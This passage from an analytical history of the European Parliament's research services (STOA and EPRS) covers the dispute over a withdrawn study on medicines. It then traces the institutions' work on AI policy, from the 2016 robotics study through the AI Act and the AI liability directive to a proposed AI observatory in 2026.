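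The official explanations were not fully consistent. According to Pharma-Brief, which relied partly on press reports, the secretariat first said it had stopped the study at the request of Panel members. The Parliament's press office replied that individual MEPs had no such right and that the study had been published by mistake before it was complete. STOA said on the social network X that it had published the study "too early and by mistake", before the Panel had approved it. The secretariat later blamed a "clerical error", saying the economists had not yet dealt with the MEPs' questions.

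The study may have been uploaded by mistake. The European Science-Media Hub, STOA's own media service, had said in its notice of the October presentation, *New STOA study on better access to medicines in the EU* (2023), that the study would appear "once finalised", so the staff did expect some further work on it. Even so, the secretariat had no clear basis for treating the MEPs' questions as a reason to call publication premature. As Science|Business and Pharma-Brief both describe the rules, the Panel could hold a study back only by deciding to send it to outside scientists for review. It had not done so, and the rules did not require researchers to answer members' questions first.

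The Panel argued about this on 23 November. Maria Manuel Leitão Marques, a Socialist MEP, warned of "a dangerous loophole" if any member could delay a study because of its conclusions. Michèle Rivasi, a Green, asked whether the head of STOA's administration was deciding such things alone. Marc Botenga, an MEP from outside the Panel, suggested giving every political group a seat on it.

On the same day STOA reissued the study with a question-and-answer section. The economists had kept their preferred option and, according to Pharma-Brief, made only minimal corrections. They rejected the complaint that they had relied on sources unrelated to medicines, estimating that at least 85% of their sources dealt specifically with pharmaceuticals. They also defended their choice of interviewees and their use of American evidence.

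The researchers' conclusions therefore survived, which is the most important test of independence. The timing is harder to excuse, because the study was off the Parliament's website for 24 days and the environment and health committee was due to discuss amendments to the reform in the first half of November. The committee heard Gamba and discussed the study only on 4 December, according to minutes from the European Parliament (2023). MEPs could find ForumDD's copy in the meantime, but a copy on a campaigner's website is easy to dismiss when the official version has been withdrawn.

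The Parliament was more open about the correspondence. In early November, a journalist at Follow the Money requested all documents on the affair (Fanta, 2023, *Documents on STOA pharma report*). The Parliament identified 60 letters and messages and released them on its public register. The secretariat said that STOA often received unsolicited comments like EFPIA's and passed them to researchers for information only.

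Ehler responded to the critics by seeking to clarify the rules. On 14 December he told the Panel that members disagreed about the purpose of their questions. Some thought members should stay out of the academic work and ask only political questions, to help them use the results. Others wanted to ask questions that would improve a study, and pointed out that members could already request an outside review. The Panel still had to decide whether it had any role in assuring academic quality, whether it had a say in when a study was ready, and what the lead member could do before the presentation. There was more agreement about outside comments. Ehler said staff had concluded that STOA should publish any documents Panel members received in connection with a presentation.

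On 18 January 2024 the Panel endorsed "guidelines for conducting and publishing studies". The Luxembourg Socialist Marc Angel explained the draft, and the ten members listed as present included Ehler, Weiss and Leitão Marques. STOA's minutes do not record how the guidelines settled the disputed points, so it is hard to say whether they closed the loophole or made the practice that had caused the trouble a regular procedure. They were only guidelines, since changing the STOA Rules themselves requires the approval of the Parliament's Bureau.

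### Who uses the research

There is little evidence of how much the research is used. STOA's 2014 survey recorded what Panel members and some staff thought of its work, so it is weak evidence of whether other MEPs used it. In its entry in EPTA's comparative table, STOA conceded that its influence was difficult to assess, partly because "legislation seldom quotes studies and reports" and partly because policymakers consult many sources. It offered indirect signs, such as the larger Panel, a "very popular" study of mass surveillance and more than 300 newsletter subscribers, though that is a small number for a parliament with so many members and staff.

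That entry dates from January 2017, when STOA described an objective measure of its effect on decisions as a future goal. Kaiser's remark that EPRS did not systematically track how its work was used suggests that the wider service had not solved the problem by 2024 either. EPRS can count enquiries, publications and page views (15 million between 2014 and 2019), but a page view might come from an MEP drafting an amendment or a student writing an essay.

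The medicines study shows why better figures would be hard to get. It was unusually prominent, partly because of its removal, and a committee working on the law discussed it. But according to Prescrire International, the Parliament adopted no amendment against transferable exclusivity vouchers when it voted on the reform in April 2024. These vouchers would reward a company for a new antibiotic by giving it longer protection from competition, which it could use for another product or sell. The economists had listed serious concerns about the vouchers, which campaigners cited in arguing for the vouchers' removal from the law. But the economists had also called the vouchers easy to introduce in the EU, so MEPs on either side could have cited the study.

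## How artificial intelligence became a major subject, 2016 to 2026

STOA had no project on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2012, and its work on the subject began with robotics. In January 2015 the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided to set up a working group on robotics and AI, according to the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Mady Delvaux, a Socialist MEP from Luxembourg, chaired the group. Its main task was to draft civil law rules, such as those on who must pay when a robot injures someone. The committee asked STOA for evidence.

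### The robotics study of 2016

Outside researchers at Technopolis Group produced STOA's foresight study *Ethical Aspects of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), which looks ahead to 2050. Cyber-physical systems are networks of computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world, such as driverless cars. Michael Henshaw of Loughborough University and Joost van Barneveld of Technopolis wrote one of the study's technical papers, according to *Will autonomous machines make us safer?* (Van Woensel and McCormack, 2016).

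*How will robots change our lives?* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes three phases of the work. The researchers began with technical trends in seven areas: disability and daily life, healthcare, farming, manufacturing, energy, transport, and security. They then brought engineers and social scientists together to imagine how these trends might develop. One scenario workshop took place on 18 February 2016, according to Maastricht University's *Ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems* (2016). Finally, they worked backwards from the scenarios to identify EU laws that might need changing, which STOA called "legal backcasting".

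The overall conclusions were rather general. Autonomous machines raised questions of liability, privacy and data ownership, and safety rules needed updating for machines that work close to people. MEPs probably got more use from STOA's separate briefing, which listed the issues in seven policy areas, the committees concerned and the laws they might have to revise.

On 16 February 2017 the Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a directive on robotics. The adopted text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), cites the STOA study near the top. The committee's version of 27 January does not, so MEPs added the citation at the last stage.

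The dates also make it unlikely that the published study shaped the main proposals. Delvaux finished the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) on 31 May 2016, and STOA's officials announced the study on 30 June. The draft already contained a "Charter on Robotics", a set of ethical codes for engineers and users. Early results may have reached Delvaux through the working group, which the study was meant to inform. But van Woensel and colleagues recommended the finished study mainly as a tool for other committees preparing opinions on the draft.

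The wording contains a few possible traces of the study. The committee asked the Commission to define "cyber physical systems" as well as smart robots, although its detailed instructions for the new law mention only the robots. The civil liberties committee's opinion discusses medical cyber-physical systems and their effect on people with disabilities, one of the study's seven areas. The transport committee neither cited the study nor used the term. Engineers already used the term widely, so these traces at most suggest that the study had some influence.

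The best-known idea in the resolution was that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer, examined the draft for one of the European Parliament's policy departments in 2016 and advised against giving robots legal personality. MEPs kept the idea anyway as an option for the Commission to consider "in the long run". The Commission never proposed the robotics directive.

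Delvaux's draft had also warned that AI might overtake human intelligence within decades and that people might lose control of it. The committee cut this to a single line about a long-term possibility but kept a call for research into long-term risks.

### Should we fear artificial intelligence?

In October 2017 STOA held a debate on whether optimism about AI was rational, with the psychologist Steven Pinker as the main speaker. In March 2018 it published *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, a collection of four essays whose authors disagreed sharply.

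Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, argued that fears of runaway superintelligence rest on myths, because each new ability takes hard work to develop and test. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, replied to Pinker that confidence about the future is rational only if people take the risk of catastrophe seriously and work to reduce it. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, argued for optimism on the condition that society handles the technology well. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global charter for AI and a ban on research that might create artificial consciousness, since conscious machines might suffer.

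The collection introduced MEPs to the dispute over advanced AI unusually early, but it did not estimate the risk or set out a plan for a law. EPRS's own January 2018 briefing, *Understanding artificial intelligence*, was more basic and explained the subject to MEPs who would soon have to vote on it.

Much of STOA's next work was on systems already in use. In March 2019, it published a study by Claude Castelluccia and Daniel Le Métayer, of the French institute Inria, on algorithms that make or support decisions about people. In April, Ansgar Koene and colleagues followed with a framework for holding those who use such algorithms to account. They proposed, among other measures, that public bodies assess an algorithm's likely effects before using it.

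Two more studies appeared in June 2020. Philip Boucher, an official in the Scientific Foresight Unit, wrote *Artificial intelligence: How does it work, why does it matter, and what can we do about it?* himself. He divided AI into three waves. In the first, programmers wrote experts' knowledge as rules. In the second, computers learned patterns from data. The third was speculative and included artificial general intelligence, systems that handle a wide range of problems as people do. Boucher thought this would need a fundamental breakthrough and focused mostly on problems caused by existing systems. He was writing more than two years before ChatGPT, and his view of what was distant is now more dated than his explanations of how AI works.

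The other study concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Giovanni Sartor, a legal scholar, wrote the study with Francesca Lagioia at the STOA Panel's request. They concluded that organisations could use AI and still comply with the regulation, but that its often vague terms gave them too little guidance. They wanted data protection authorities to supply that guidance and saw no need for major changes to the law.

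### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence

In December 2019 the STOA Panel decided to set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence to produce studies, hold public events and give people inside and outside the Parliament a place to exchange information on AI. The Commission had promised legislation on AI, so MEPs had good reason to want this work in one place. The Centre gathered the Parliament's publications on AI in an online repository, and in 2020 it began a partnership with the OECD's parliamentary network.

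The Centre seems to have been mainly a label for work that the Scientific Foresight Unit's officials were already doing. Its present status is unclear. Marcus Scheuren's OECD biography still places the Centre in that unit, but STOA's current page on the subject, *AI-related activities*, does not mention it. The page's stated aim is to improve "the quality and coherence of discussion and policy-making" on AI, and STOA used to describe the Centre's aim in nearly the same words. Most likely, STOA quietly stopped using the name but continued the work.

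### What would EU rules on AI be worth?

While STOA explained the technology, EPRS's European Added Value Unit estimated the possible benefits of new laws, work that also grew out of the robotics resolution. Tatjana Evas, an EPRS analyst, began with driverless cars. In February 2018 she estimated that common EU rules on liability and insurance could be worth about 148 billion euros if they brought forward the adoption of such cars by five years. The estimate depends heavily on that condition, and nobody knew how much liability rules were delaying adoption.

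In September 2020 Evas published two assessments to support legal affairs committee reports. In the one on ethics, she estimated that a common EU framework for AI could add 294.9 billion euros to the EU's GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. In the one on liability, she put the gain at 54.8 billion euros from faster research and development alone, and at 498.3 billion with wider benefits such as fewer accidents and better health. The result therefore depends mostly on which benefits are counted. She also assumed that clear rules would speed up the use of AI, which both critics and producers of the technology have disputed.

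The Parliament adopted both reports on 20 October 2020. Its resolution on ethics cited Evas's assessment and several STOA works, including the essays on fear. In the resolution on liability, it called for strict liability for high-risk AI, meaning that operators pay for harm their systems cause even when they are not at fault. Other AI would remain under fault-based rules.

These citations show that EPRS and STOA had become regular suppliers of research to MEPs working on AI, but not where the central idea came from. The Commission had already proposed stricter rules for high-risk AI in a February 2020 white paper, seven months before the assessments appeared.

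### EPRS and the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. In July 2021 Hubert Dalli, of EPRS's Ex-Ante Impact Assessment Unit, appraised the evidence in the Commission's impact assessment. Tambiama Madiega, an analyst in EPRS's Members' Research Service, wrote a briefing on the proposal and updated it as the law moved through the Parliament and the Council. In June 2023, when the Parliament settled its negotiating position, EPRS wrote a two-page note summarising the changes MEPs wanted.

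In March 2023 Madiega published a short paper on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many tasks. It discussed privacy, copyright, liability and disinformation. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for these models. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to regulate them, and the final Act has a chapter on them.

The Council had already put provisions on general-purpose AI into its own version of the AI Act in December 2022, so the paper is unlikely to be the origin of that chapter. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the lobbying around it probably did far more to draw MEPs' attention to the issue. The paper probably helped them understand a dispute that had already begun.

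STOA's media service, the European Science-Media Hub, wrote in *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence* (2024) that STOA had been "feeding the discussions" on the AI Act. It also called STOA's work "fundamental" in preparing the Parliament's debates on five other digital laws, among them the Data Act and the Digital Services Act. The article cites no study, amendment or legal provision to support these claims. It is plausible that STOA contributed to the AI Act discussions, since the legal affairs committee had used its work in 2020 and some Panel members sat on committees that dealt with the Act. But the claim that its work was fundamental to the other debates needs evidence, which STOA has not supplied.

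The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages, and EPRS now helps MEPs keep track of them. Tristan Marcelin of the Members' Research Service wrote a timeline, *AI Act* (2025), and last updated it on 21 October 2026, after the EU had amended the Act that year. Under the original law, the main obligations would all have applied by August 2027, but the Act will now take full effect in 2028.

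The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in late 2025 to simplify how the Act applies. The Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled them jointly, and their report, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), went to the full Parliament in March 2026. A reliable timeline of these steps is modest work compared with a STOA study, but it meets the sort of need the Parliament created EPRS to serve.

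### The AI liability directive

EPRS had a better opportunity to influence a law with the AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. The directive would have helped people who sued over harm caused by AI. They would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could have presumed that the fault led to the harmful output unless the defendant disproved it. The proposal was weaker than the strict liability rules that the Parliament had asked for in 2020.

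The legal affairs committee, with the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss in charge of the file, asked EPRS for a complementary impact assessment, a type of study that fills gaps in the Commission's own assessment. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, wrote the study, and EPRS published it in September 2024.

Hacker's two main criticisms were that the Commission had not examined all the reasonable policy options and that it had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. These were serious because the Commission had preferred the weaker rules without properly testing the alternative.

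He then recommended a much broader law that would cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software in general, as well as the AI Act's high-risk category. He also discussed a mixture of strict and fault-based liability, close to what the Parliament had wanted in 2020. Finally, he proposed turning the directive into a regulation on software liability. Each member state writes its own law to implement a directive, so a regulation, which applies directly, would reduce the differences between countries.

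The argument for covering all software is that victims should not have to prove that a faulty program counts as AI. The opposition was partly political, because many governments and companies doubted that the EU needed even the narrow directive. The EU had just agreed a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies from 9 December 2026. Under that law, producers must pay for harm caused by defective products even if the victim cannot prove fault. It does not cover, for example, a job applicant wrongly rejected because an employer used a working system carelessly.

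On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI liability proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Voss objected, but the Commission formally withdrew it later that year. The Parliament had never voted on its own version, so there is no final text to compare with Hacker's recommendations.

The study still did what the committee had asked, and the service that produced it was willing to tell the Commission that its analysis was inadequate. The study may even have made agreement slightly harder, because MEPs who wanted a stronger law could cite it in support of a new and broader proposal, while opponents could cite it as proof that the existing one was badly prepared. The much larger obstacle was that too few governments wanted the directive, and a study was unlikely to change that.

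### From healthcare to advanced AI

Healthcare has been one of STOA's steadier interests. In June 2022 it published a study by Karim Lekadir and colleagues that identified seven risks of medical AI, including errors that harm patients, biased results and gaps in accountability. On 2 December 2026 STOA's media service, the European Science-Media Hub, returned to patient safety and privacy in *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy* (2026). The European Parliament's research site also featured an article on gender bias and AI in November 2026, but it came from a policy department, not STOA.

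STOA's introduction to its AI work now starts with the release of ChatGPT and describes AI as a good example of why politicians need scientific foresight. It also refers to a 2024 report on AI and democracy by the EPTA network. It does not mention the possibility that people might lose control of very capable systems, although STOA published essays on this in 2018. An introduction cannot reflect everything STOA has studied, but this one suggests that STOA chooses not to present AI in terms of the risks from advanced systems.

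MEPs themselves have become more concerned with AI. On 12 November 2026, the Parliament adopted a resolution on what AI means for the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). MEPs called for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU taking a leading role. They also wanted AI to support lawmaking in the EU institutions without replacing politicians' responsibility for decisions.

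### The proposed AI observatory

The same resolution proposes a new unit in the Parliament's administration, the "European Parliament AI observatory". According to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026), the observatory would help committees evaluate AI laws already in force and analyse how AI affects democratic processes and the balance between the EU institutions. It would have to be "budget-neutral", so the Parliament would presumably use existing staff.

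The European Parliament's *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), a draft report that the Greek MEP Emmanouil Kefalogiannis wrote in March for the constitutional affairs committee, describes the idea in more detail. The observatory would be permanent, serve every committee and have no power to regulate. It would look for gaps and overlaps between AI laws, monitor the AI systems that the Parliament uses, and help monitor elections. Kefalogiannis also wanted the chair of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act, to invite the observatory to the board's meetings. He was due to present the draft to members of national parliaments on 14 April, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026).

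Kefalogiannis argued that the Parliament needed its own expertise and institutional memory on AI. Welle had made a similar argument for EPRS more than a decade earlier, but the draft doesn't mention EPRS or STOA or cite any of their studies. It warns against duplicating the work of the Commission's AI Office but doesn't discuss duplicating that of the Parliament's own researchers. It states that the observatory could build on existing expertise and services, which would allow EPRS to run it.

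EPRS would be the natural place for the observatory, since it already evaluates existing laws and its Scientific Foresight Unit has years of experience with AI. The STOA Panel would be a less suitable supervisor, because it chooses among proposals and the observatory would have to serve all committees. The policy departments could also host it, since they already work for committees. The decision is up to the Parliament's Bureau, and the resolution does not oblige it to create the observatory.

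If the Bureau creates it, its staff will matter more than its name. A few analysts who spend years on AI could help committees in ways that one-off studies by outside experts cannot. If it only collects other departments' publications under a new heading, it will be hard to distinguish from the Centre for Artificial Intelligence.
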